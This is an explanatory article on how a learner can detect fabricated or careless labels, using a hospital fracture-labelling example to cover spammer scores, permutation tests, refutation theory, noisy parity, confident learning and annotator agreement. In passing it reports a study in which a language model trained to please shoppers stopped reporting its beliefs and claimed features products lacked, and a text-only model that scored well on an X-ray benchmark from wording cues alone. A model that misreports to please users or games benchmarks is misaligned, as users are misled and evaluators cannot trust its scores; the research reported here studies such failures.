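# Detecting fabricated labels: how a learner can tell that a supervisor did not look

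## What makes a label fabricated

A label is the answer an annotator gives about an item of data, such as "fracture" for an X-ray, "toxic" for a comment, or "better" for one of two chatbot replies. The annotator may be a person or a program. Machine-learning systems learn from labels, and developers use further labels to test what the systems have learned. The system being trained is the learner, and whoever supplies its labels, ratings or rewards is the supervisor. Training and testing both rest on the assumption that the annotator examined the item before answering. But some annotators guess, give the same answer every time, or paste in a chatbot's answer, and a few answer wrongly on purpose. Statisticians have studied unreliable annotators since the 1970s, and much of their work deals with cases where nobody knows the right answers.

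### Five annotators, a thousand scans

Take 1,000 X-ray scans, of which 300 show a fracture and 700 do not. Five annotators label all of them.

The looker examines every scan and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the bone is broken. The guesser never opens a file and says "fracture" at random on 30% of the scans, having heard that this is the usual share of fractures. The constant annotator says "no fracture" every time. The copier pastes in a chatbot's answer. The liar examines the scans as accurately as the looker, then reports the opposite of what they show.

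The figures for the looker and the copier are close to real ones. Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, gave 300 X-rays of injured patients to six specialist physicians and three chatbots. The three emergency physicians had a median accuracy of 90.3%. In December 2025, ChatGPT-5.2, the chatbot the copier uses in the example, caught 70% of the fractures (sensitivity) and cleared 96% of the intact bones (specificity).

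| Annotator | Says "fracture" on the 300 broken | Says "fracture" on the 700 intact | Accuracy | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looker | 270 | 70 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Guesser | 90 | 210 | 58% | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Copier | 210 | 28 | 88.2% | 0.66 |
| Liar | 30 | 630 | 10% | −0.80 |

These are expected counts; a real guesser would land a little to either side.

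### Why accuracy misleads

The constant annotator is right on all 700 intact scans, so it scores 70%. The guesser matches the truth on 30% of the broken scans and 70% of the intact ones, so it scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Their scores differ by 12 points even though neither has looked at a scan.

A chatbot that does process the images can score below the constant annotator. In *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, Erginoğlu, Ülgen and colleagues (2026) reported a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 66.8% for ChatGPT-5. Those rates would give an accuracy of 69.8% on the thousand scans here.

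Accuracy depends on both the annotator's ability and the share of positive cases. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, proposed a measure that does not depend on that share. They call an annotator a spammer if the chance of each label is the same whatever the true answer is. For yes-or-no labels, this means that sensitivity plus specificity equals 1, so the guesser and the constant annotator both correctly get zero in the last column of the table.

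These probabilities form the annotator's confusion matrix, which has one row for each true answer and one column for each label the annotator might give. The looker's row for broken bones is 90% "fracture" and 10% "no fracture", and the row for intact bones is 10% and 90%. A spammer's rows are identical, as with the guesser, whose rows are both 30% "fracture" and 70% "no fracture".

Real confusion matrices can come very close to this. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) showed older chatbots the wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of them with fractures. GPT-4o labeled 427 of the 500 injured children and 428 of the 500 uninjured ones as having a fracture. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the counts were 145 and 150. Both models had an accuracy of about 50%. At the example's hospital, where only 30% of scans show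 a fracture, GPT-4o's accuracy would drop to about 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would rise to about 58%, even though neither model's labels give any information about which wrists are fractured.

### The definition, and why it needs the cheap signal

Raykar and Yu's test doesn't catch the copier, whose labels depend strongly on the truth (0.66 in the last column) because the chatbot's answers do. But the copier has added nothing to those answers, so anyone with the same chatbot could have had the same thousand labels without hiring an annotator.

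The copier used a cheap signal, which is an answer obtainable without doing the work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of cheating on cheap signals, with chatbot output as the main case. Cheap signals existed before chatbots, and *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays by length, formatting and the number of grammatical errors, all visible at a glance. Stereotypes are also cheap signals, as is the knowledge that most scans are normal.

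So the definition has to ask what a label adds once the cheap signal is known. A label is fabricated if, given the cheap signal, it is independent of the true answer. In symbols, with L for the label, Y for the truth and Z for the cheap signal:

Pr(L | Y, Z) = Pr(L | Z)

Someone who already has Z learns nothing more about the item from L.

The chatbot answered "no fracture" for 762 scans, of which 90 are broken and 672 are intact. The copier and the constant annotator both say "no fracture" for all 762. The guesser says "fracture" for 30% of the broken scans and 30% of the intact ones. Within this group, all three produce labels that carry no information about which scans are broken, so all three meet the definition. If the looker's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's, the looker finds 81 of the 90 fractures the chatbot missed, which is what the hospital was paying for, and wrongly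 says "fracture" for only about 67 of the 672 intact scans.

Under this definition, fabricated labels can still be accurate. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a text-only language model trained on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the model beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average, using clues in the questions' wording and the benchmark's structure. Its answers were all fabricated, since it had no X-ray to examine. Its accuracy would disappear in a clinic where nobody writes the questions in the benchmark's style.

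The definition depends on naming the right easily obtained signal. Someone who checks the copier's labels against a different chatbot from the one the copier used will find information in them that this chatbot's answers don't explain, and may mistake the labels for honest work.

### The liar passes

Among the same 762 scans, the liar says "fracture" for 9 of the 90 with a fracture and for about 605 of the 672 without one. These labels depend on the truth as strongly as the looker's do, but in the opposite direction, so any test for missing information will fail to detect the liar. Raykar and Yu square the quantity in the last column to get their spammer score, which gives the looker and the liar the same score of 0.64.

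Flipping all of the liar's labels makes them as good as the looker's, so throwing them away would waste information. Flipping the guesser's labels doesn't help, because they are still noise afterwards. Labels can therefore be uninformative or reversed, and the two problems have different remedies.

Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth, from the bullshitter, who is indifferent to it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference in language models by estimating how probable a model takes a statement to be, then correlating that belief with what the model asserts. A correlation near +1 indicates sincerity, one near −1 systematic lying, and one near zero indifference. In one experiment, a model acting as a shopping assistant said that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 87.5% of cases where the product had it and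 11.8% of cases where it did not. After training that rewarded the model for satisfying users, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%. The gap had shrunk from 76 points to 30, which moved the model a good part of the way towards the constant annotator. The researchers estimate that the model's beliefs had not become much less accurate, but that it had stopped reporting them.

To tell annotators who looked from annotators who lied, a checker needs some known answers or good reason to believe that most annotators are honest. The labels alone are not enough, because two liars working separately agree on 820 of the 1,000 scans, as do two annotators who looked. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) proves a general version of this: a scoring rule with no prior knowledge of how the answers are distributed cannot guarantee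 that honest annotators score higher than annotators who all consistently relabel what they saw.

A subtler liar might reverse the answer on a random half of the scans. The expected sensitivity and specificity are then both 50%, and the last column is zero. Flipping every label no longer helps, and the confusion matrix is the same as that of an annotator who tosses a coin.

### Measuring the test as well as the annotator

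The most obvious outside help is a trusted label, meaning one known to be right. Suppose follow-up treatment has confirmed the answer for 50 of the thousand scans, 15 broken and 35 intact, and the hospital flags any annotator who gets 40 or fewer of these right. It will flag the constant annotator, who gets 35, and almost certainly the guesser, who averages 29, and the liar, who averages 5.

About 2.5% of annotators who did look will also fail, through bad luck. This share is the test's false-positive rate. A stricter pass mark would catch more fabricators but also accuse more honest annotators, and no pass mark here removes that trade-off.

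The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a test separates fabricators from honest annotators without requiring a pass mark. It is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen fabricator as more suspect than a randomly chosen honest annotator, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ranking annotators by their score on the 50 trusted scans gives an AUC of nearly 1 for guessers against lookers, but only about 0.62 for copiers against lookers, because copiers get 44 right on average and lookers get 45. If a third of the fabricators are guessers, a third constant and a third copiers, the overall AUC is 0.87, but the test still misses 95% of the copiers at the hospital's pass mark.

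Trusted labels must include cases both with and without the condition being labelled. *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* tested five chatbots on fifty X-rays and reported detection rates from 39.6% to 99.6%, but every X-ray showed a fracture, so an annotator who always said "fracture" would have scored 100%. Trusted labels also come from people, who can disagree. The two orthopaedic specialists who set the reference answers for Erginoğlu and colleagues disagreed on 46 of 1,136 patients and needed a third to decide. People also dispute what should count as an error when experts honestly differ.

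Conditional independence, which matters whenever annotators are compared with each other, is the assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's errors give no information about another's. Two lookers who satisfy it are both wrong on about 10 of the 1,000 scans (10% of 10%). Two copiers pasting the same chatbot reply are both wrong on 118, compared with the 28 expected under independence. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) trace the assumption to the Dawid-Skene model of the late 1970s, which estimates every annotator's confusion matrix from the labels alone. They warn that colluding annotators are especially damaging to methods that rely on this assumption.

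### Four comparisons

A single label looks the same whether or not anyone examined the scan. A learner can detect fabrication only by comparing labels with something else, and there are four options for that comparison.

1. **The items.** If a label records an observation, changing the item should change the label. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tried this on models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and one model answered Yes whatever the image was: a real constant annotator.
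2. **Other annotators.** Two lookers agree on 820 scans, a looker and a guesser on about 564. Raw agreement is treacherous, however, since two constant annotators agree on all 1,000.
3. **Trusted answers.** These catch the liar, whom agreement with other liars would protect. They are scarce and often expensive.
4. **The usual pattern of real data.** In a hospital where about 30% of scans show fractures, an annotator who reports none in a thousand stands out, and so does the liar, who reports 660. The guesser reports 300 and looks perfect.

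### What a signature can prove

Each comparison can reveal a signature, a pattern that a particular way of producing labels tends to leave. A signature is evidence of how the labels were produced, but it does not establish what the annotator intended, and the word "fabricated" can suggest more guilt than the statistics support.

An annotator who works like the looker on half of the scans and like the guesser on the rest has an expected sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 80%. A conscientious trainee who examines every scan but is not yet very good could produce the same confusion matrix. Even a score of zero could mean, according to Raykar and Yu, that the annotator did not look, did not understand the labelling criteria, or was a bot. GPT-4o received all of those children's X-rays and still produced labels about as uninformative as the guesser's.

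In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s in which one of the 60 treatment centres had committed fraud. The analyst did not know which one. The software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre and marked five as atypical. The fraudulent centre ranked second. The top-ranked centre had older and sicker patients than the rest, which explained every oddity in its data. A monitor who acted on the ranking alone would have accused the wrong doctors first. Blood tests confirmed the fraud at the second-ranked centre. The drug concentrations did not fit the prescribed doses, and the samples were mixtures taken from a few individuals.

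## Checking labels against the items they describe

Suppose the hospital has only one annotator's labels and no confirmed diagnoses. It can still check the labels against the X-rays. If the annotator examined the X-rays, the labels depend on what they show, so a program trained on some of the labelled X-rays should be able to predict the labels on others. If the annotator tossed a coin for each X-ray, the program can predict those labels only by luck.

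### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how far luck would go. Golland and Fischl used one in 2003 to judge classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans, and Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined the method more generally. The hospital would proceed like this:

1. Split the thousand scans at random into 800 for training and 200 to hold out.
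2. Train a classifier, a program that predicts a label from an image, on the annotator's labels for the 800.
3. Count how many of the 200 held-out labels the classifier's predictions match.
4. Shuffle the 200 labels so that each lands on a random scan, and count the matches again. Do this 999 times.
5. Take the number of shuffles that matched at least as well as the real labels, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value, and a small one means that luck is a poor explanation.

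Ojala and Garriga shuffle the labels of the whole dataset and retrain the classifier each time. Shuffling only the 200 held-out labels takes less computation and is still valid, because if the labels are unrelated to the images, every ordering of those 200 was equally likely.

Possible results for three of the annotators look like this:

| | Looker | Guesser | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scans the annotator labels "fracture" | 68 | 60 | 0 |
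| Held-out scans the classifier labels "fracture" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Scans both label "fracture" | 43 | 14 | 0 |
| Matches out of 200 | 158 | 128 | 200 |
| Average matches after shuffling | 113 | 124 | 200 |
| Shuffles that do at least as well | almost none | about 28% | all |

The classifier matches 64% of the guesser's labels, but it also matches 62% on average when those labels are shuffled. It matches all of the constant annotator's labels, shuffled or not, so the p-value is 1. It matches 158 of the looker's labels, far more than the 124 that shuffled labels would reach only about 5% of the time. A program that always answered "no fracture" would match 132 of the looker's labels, so a classifier could do worse than that program and still show that the labels are related to the images.

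The liar and the copier pass this test too. To catch the copier, the hospital can collect the chatbot's answers itself and shuffle labels only among scans that got the same answer. The copier's labels are identical within each group, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1. The looker can still pass this stricter test, but the evidence is weak, because most of the looker's advantage comes from fractures the chatbot missed, and there will be only about 18 of those among the 200 held-out scans.

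A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Eight hundred scans may be too few to teach a classifier what a fracture looks like, in which case even labels from a supervisor who looked at the scans will seem random.

### Why the labels must be held out

Step 3 would be worthless on the 800 training scans, because a network can fit the labels it was trained on even when they are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing its labels with random ones. One network, a small version of Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs but only 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. With the real labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training, but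 scored 85.75% on new photographs.

The training score was therefore identical for real and random labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, and the networks could even fit random labels on images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

A small network can memorise labels. The researchers constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n items, each described by d numbers. For 800 scans of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 11,600 parameters, compared with 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

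They also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily toward chance as the share of corrupted labels grew. Held-out accuracy therefore roughly indicates how much signal the labels contain, as well as whether they contain any.

Before these experiments, learning theorists often judged a set of rules by its ability to fit random labels. Rademacher complexity measures this ability as the best correlation that any rule in the set achieves with coin flips, on average. If it is low and a rule from the set fits the training labels well, the fit is unlikely to be an accident. For large networks it is close to its maximum, so a good fit in training could still be an accident. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the experiment that deep networks do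 not have a simple model class "even in the effective sense", although they generalise well on natural data.

### Refutation

When labels fail the permutation test, the cause may be the annotator or the classifier. A different classifier might have found a pattern in the labels, and the hospital can't try every classifier. In work on refutation, theorists have determined how far this problem can be avoided.

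Write each label as +1 or −1. The correlation between a rule and the labels is the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a rule that matches 60% of the labels has a correlation of 0.2. Fix a class of rules, such as every rule of the form "fracture if at least three of these features are present". Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, define a refutation algorithm for the class as one that receives m labelled items and outputs either "structure" or "noise", with two guarantees:

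- If some rule in the class has a correlation of at least δ with the labels, the output is "structure" with probability at least 2/3.
- If the labels are fair coin flips, the output is "noise" with probability at least 2/3.

Labels that follow a rule outside the class come with no guarantee at all. The algorithm may give either answer.

The name comes from logic. Each labelled item is an equation that the unknown rule has to satisfy, and coin-flip labels produce a system of equations that almost certainly has no solution. Refuting the system means certifying that it has no solution. In *On Learning vs. Refutation*, Vadhan (2017) studied the version in which honest labels exactly match some rule in the class. Kothari and Livni's version is closer to the hospital's situation because it allows an annotator who is often wrong.

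However, a guesser may be more like a biased coin than a fair one. The one at the hospital says "fracture" 30% of the time. An algorithm could satisfy both guarantees and still mistake that imbalance for structure. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, define a stricter task in which the algorithm must also answer "noise" for coins with a range of biases. The permutation test handles the same problem because shuffling keeps the number of "fracture" labels fixed.

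### Why detecting structure is as hard as learning it

Kothari and Livni proved that an efficient algorithm for refutation can be turned into one for agnostic learning, and vice versa. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts almost as well as the best rule in the class, even if none fits perfectly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

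Turning a learner into a refutation algorithm takes little more than the hospital's procedure. The algorithm splits the items in two, runs the learner on one part, and measures the correlation between the learner's rule and the labels in the other part. It outputs "structure" if the correlation is at least δ/2. Kothari and Livni's proof uses 64/δ² held-out labels in addition to those the learner needs, so 1,600 held-out labels when δ is 0.2. With that many, coin-flip labels would usually give a correlation within about 0.025 of zero, well below the cutoff of 0.1.

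The other direction is surprising, because a refutation algorithm returns one word and a learner has to return a rule. The proof extracts a rule by running the refutation algorithm on altered data. It starts with m items and their real labels, then replaces the labels one at a time with coin flips. The algorithm outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3 when all the labels are real, and at most 1/3 when all of them are coin flips. The probability falls by at least 1/3 over m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 1/(3m) or more.

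At that position, the algorithm's output depends on whether the label is real. To predict a new item's label, the learner puts the item in that position, runs the algorithm once with the label +1 and once with −1, and chooses the label that makes the output "structure" more likely. The learner doesn't know in advance which position works, so it tries each one and checks the resulting rules on fresh data.

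The rule this produces can have a correlation with the labels as low as 2/(3m), so with m at 1,000 it may be right only 50.03% of the time. That is still enough for boosting, a standard technique that combines many weak rules into a strong one and needs only a reliable advantage over chance. The resulting learner needs on the order of m³ labels, while the refutation algorithm needed m.

Vadhan proved the corresponding equivalence for labels that match a rule exactly, and *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) extends the result to the agnostic case. In *Learning versus Refutation in Noninteractive Local Differential Privacy*, Edmonds, Nikolov and Pitassi (2022) studied data from people who protect their privacy by each sending a single randomised message. The conversion above fails in this setting because it has to query the data again with questions that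 depend on earlier answers. They showed that agnostic learning and refutation still need about the same amount of data in this setting.

A learner can therefore efficiently confirm that labels follow a rule only if it could efficiently learn that rule. When a specialist's diagnoses depend on patterns that no fast algorithm can learn from examples, there are some such patterns for which no fast test can distinguish the specialist's labels from coin flips. If labels look random to a learner, the supervisor may have made them up, or the learner may be unable to detect the pattern.

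The equivalence can also help in building learning algorithms. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a class of simple circuits for which a test that separates structure from randomness led to a learning algorithm, and no other technique for learning that class is known.

### Noisy parity

The standard hard case is noisy parity. Each item consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and the true answer depends on ten of them, but the learner hasn't been told which ten. The answer is +1 if an odd number of the ten are "yes" and −1 otherwise. The annotator knows the rule and applies it carefully, but gets a random 10% of the items wrong.

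These labels are as good as those from a supervisor who looked, but they look like coin flips. If the facts are random, no single fact correlates with the label, and neither does any combination of nine of the ten that the rule uses, so a learner gets no hint that it is close. Without noise, the learner could solve for the rule with ordinary algebra on a little over a thousand labels, but noise introduces errors that compound through the calculation and make this method fail.

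The difficulty is computing time, not a shortage of data. With unlimited time, a learner could identify the right set of ten facts from a thousand labels, since the right set would match about 900 of them and wrong sets would match about 500. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, and checking a billion of them every second would take some eight million years. Faster methods exist, but researchers usually assume that none avoids this kind of growth in running time as the number of relevant facts increases.

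Goldberg and colleagues describe such problems in terms of compression. A thousand fair coin flips take about 1,000 bits to write down, even for a reader who already has the items. The noisy parity labels take about 547 bits, 78 to identify the ten facts and 469 to record which labels are wrong. These labels therefore have a shorter description, but it is an open question whether anyone can find it in reasonable time.

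The rule would be much easier to find if the learner could invent items and ask the annotator to label them. It could then make pairs of items that differ in only one fact. The two labels agree 82% of the time if that fact is irrelevant and 18% of the time if it is one of the ten relevant facts. Forty such pairs for each fact, or 80,000 labels in total, would almost certainly reveal the rule. But Lange and Qiao found that if the learner must also either verify its assumptions about where the items come from or decline to answer, asking for labels gives it at most a polynomial advantage over agnostic learning from random examples.

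The kind of error matters as well as the amount. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a learner that relies only on statistical averages of the labelled data can tolerate random errors at any rate below 50%. Many classes of rules can be learned this way, though parity is a notable exception. If an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, the problem is equivalent to agnostic learning, for which efficient algorithms that work for every distribution of items are known only for a few fairly simple classes.

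Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, and work in 2026 cast doubt on other assumptions of this type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, neither of which is built on noisy parity. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, ML-KEM, relies on the hardness of learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that does its arithmetic with larger numbers instead of odd and even. This is some reassurance about noisy parity, but only indirect. The two companies have restricted access to the findings, so outsiders can't check whether any of them bear on noisy parity.

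### Estimating how often the labels are wrong

Once labels have passed a test for structure, the next thing to find out is how many are wrong. Researchers on noisy labels call the confusion matrix a transition matrix, and write Tᵢⱼ for its entry in the row for true answer i and the column for label j. If the errors depend only on the true answer and on nothing else about the item, then for an item x:

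Pr(L = j | x) = Σᵢ Pr(Y = i | x) · Tᵢⱼ

Let p be the probability that a given scan shows a fracture. The looker says "fracture" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, the guesser with probability 0.3 whatever p is, and the liar with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. The number multiplying p in each expression is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

A classifier trained on the labels can estimate the left-hand side of the equation, but the right-hand side contains two unknowns, and many combinations of them give the same result. Suppose the estimated chance of a "fracture" label runs from 0.1 on some scans to 0.9 on others. The looker could produce this range on clear images, and so could a perfect annotator on blurred images that leave a 10% doubt about whether the bone is broken.

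Anchor points, which are items whose true answer is certain, break the tie. A scan of a bone in two separate pieces is one example. For that scan p equals 1, so the estimated chances of each label form a row of the matrix. When nobody has picked out anchor points by hand, a common shortcut is to use the scans to which the classifier gives the highest probability of each label. This fails on the liar because the scans most likely to get the liar's "fracture" label are the intact ones. The method would treat an intact bone as a certain fracture and estimate the liar's accuracy at 90%.

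Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) also identifies individual labels that are probably wrong. It trains classifiers so that each scan gets a prediction from one that wasn't trained on its label. For each answer, it then sets a threshold equal to the average probability the classifiers give that answer among the scans labelled with it. If the threshold for "fracture" is 0.7, a scan labelled "no fracture" with a predicted fracture probability of 0.8 is counted as a likely fracture with the wrong label. The method uses the counts of such cases to estimate the matrix and lists their labels for rechecking. Because each answer has its own threshold, a classifier that consistently gives fractures low probabilities doesn't distort the count much. With the guesser, the thresholds settle at about 0.3 and 0.7, the overall frequencies of the two labels, and chance determines which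 scans exceed them.

Wrong labels can also be detected during training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) found that networks can memorise wrong labels but usually fit the correct ones first. If a supervisor looks at ten scans that appear to show a broken bone, typically nine of the labels will say "fracture". Each training step combines the adjustments from many scans, so the nine outweigh the one. The network comes to predict "fracture" for all ten, and only later memorises the exception. In between, the wrong label stands out because its loss, the penalty for a mismatch between prediction and label, is still high.

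Stopping training at the right moment and rechecking the high-loss items works well when most labels are right and the errors are scattered. A correctly labelled but unusual scan also has a high loss, so the method will wrongly flag rare injuries. The guesser's labels contain no consistent majority to learn first, so there is no right moment to stop.

### What rechecking has found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag possible label errors in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, then had people review the flagged labels. On average, the reviewers confirmed about half of them as wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were errors across the ten datasets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These are lower bounds because nobody reviewed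 most of the labels that the method did not flag. The figures are also dated, since they describe older datasets and much weaker classifiers.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the classifier. It rechecked a benchmark of 4,917 words in context, each labelled with its dictionary sense, which other researchers had already corrected once. Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on the benchmark and flagged the 363 items on which at least six gave a different answer from the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then judged each flagged item separately, without seeing the existing label or the models' answers. A majority replaced the label on 211 items, confirmed it on 96, and could not settle on an answer for the other 56.

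That is a better hit rate than in 2021, but it doesn't give an error rate for the benchmark, since the lexicographers saw only items selected using the models. Errors that the models share with the original annotators would not have reached them. The corrections raised GPT-5.5's measured accuracy from 91.8% to 95.6%, with no change to its answers.

The researchers also relabelled SemCor, the training corpus for most older systems of this kind, which contains 226,036 labelled words. GPT-5.5's labels differed from the originals for 21.3% of the words. Labels from Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different company, differed for 21.9%, with much the same pattern across parts of speech. These differences don't show which labels are right, so the researchers retrained three older systems on the GPT-5.5 labels and changed nothing else. Accuracy on an established test set with its original human labels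 rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points, when it should have fallen if the new labels had been mostly mistakes.

Almost all of the improvement was on words used in a sense other than the first one the dictionary lists. On words used in their first sense, the retrained systems did slightly worse. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the errors in SemCor's original labels leaned too heavily toward the first sense. An annotator can pick the first sense without reading the sentence and be right most of the time. The labels don't show whether SemCor's annotators did this or read the sentence and chose the familiar sense anyway.

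### Labels that are predictable for the wrong reason

All these methods give better results for labels that a program can predict from the items, and an annotator can produce such labels without doing the job. Suppose an annotator reads the patient's age off the corner of each scan and reports a fracture for everyone over 70. Because this rule is simple and has no exceptions, a classifier that picks up the printed age will match nearly all 200 held-out labels, compared with 158 for the annotator who looked at the scans properly. The permutation test also gives the age-based labels a very small p-value, confident learning finds almost nothing to correct, and the network fits every label early.

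The remedy is a partial-input baseline, a second classifier trained on only the part of the item that someone could use without doing the work. The learner then measures how well this classifier predicts the labels. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the main datasets, crowdworkers received a first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each of the three answers. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the second sentence. It should have been right no more than a third of the time, but it was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, two of these datasets.

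When asked for a contradiction, the workers often used words like "nobody" or "no". When asked for a sentence that followed from the first, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets and on several of them did better than always guessing the most common answer. These workers weren't fabricating, and many of their labels were correct. But a model could get most of its score without comparing the two sentences, much as the text-only model in *MIRAGE* answered questions about X-rays it had never received.

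In the hospital case, the learner can compare a classifier that sees everything, including the full image, with one that sees only the patient's age. If the first predicts the labels no better than the second, nothing indicates that the annotator looked beyond age. The permutation test can be adapted as it was for the copier, by shuffling labels only among patients of similar age. Ojala and Garriga's paper describes a second test that can help when each item is a list of features. It shuffles each feature separately among items with the same label, which preserves each feature's own link to the label but breaks up combinations of features. A classifier that does just as well on the shuffled items was using the features one by one, as it would if the labels came from age alone.

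A strong partial-input baseline does not prove fabrication, because older people do break more bones, and so age also predicts the labels of a supervisor who did look. The comparison also needs a classifier good enough to find what the image adds, so the limits on refutation apply here too. It can only detect a stereotype that somebody thought to test.

Fabricators can exploit the same limits. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) studies how to train a model to produce synthetic labels that no observer in a given class can tell from real ones, and links that task to agnostic learning. A checker in that class cannot detect such labels, because each of its rules has nearly the same correlation with the invented labels as with the real ones.

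Errors that depend on the item cause trouble even when the annotator is honest. An annotator might examine every scan, miss all 60 hairline fractures among the 300 broken bones, and get everything else right. The labels then follow a consistent rule, "displaced fracture", which a classifier can learn. Anchor points will probably be obvious breaks, on which this annotator makes no mistakes, so the estimated error rate is zero. In the equation, the matrix T now varies with x, so any proposed truth can fit the labels under some choice of errors. With one label per scan, no number of scans is enough to tell whether the annotator is labeling fractures carelessly or labeling displaced fractures perfectly. Labels from three annotators per scan can sometimes settle this, provided they don't all miss the same hairline fractures.

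## Comparing annotators without knowing the right answers

When several annotators label the same scans, a learner can check their labels against one another. Medicine faced this problem before machine learning did, because a patient's record may hold several clinicians' judgements about a condition that nobody ever confirms. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from such judgements alone.

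Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery* says the anaesthetists worked from a standard form for each patient. The first went through the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others went through them once. This produced 315 ratings, but the right answers were unknown.

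### Why agreement reveals accuracy

Four annotators label a new batch of 1,000 scans, half of which show fractures. Whether or not the bone is broken, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, while D labels by tossing a coin. The hospital knows none of this and sees only how often the annotators agree.

On a yes-or-no question, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are conditionally independent, A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the scans. The formula gets simpler with b = 2p − 1 in place of the accuracy p, so that b is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong:

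Pr(agree) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + b₁b₂) / 2

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of the two b's.

| Pair | Agreement | b₁b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |
| D and anyone else | 50% | 0 |

To find A's accuracy, the hospital multiplies the two products that involve A and divides by the one that doesn't. B and C cancel out:

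b_A² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So b_A is 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. Dividing the other products by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D, or accuracies of 80%, 70% and 50%. All four accuracies are correct. But b_A could also be −0.8, since that also squares to 0.64. A, B and C would then be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and the hospital needs some outside reason to rule that out.

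Measured agreement rates fluctuate, and the division magnifies this. The estimate of A's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 scans and about 8 points with 100.

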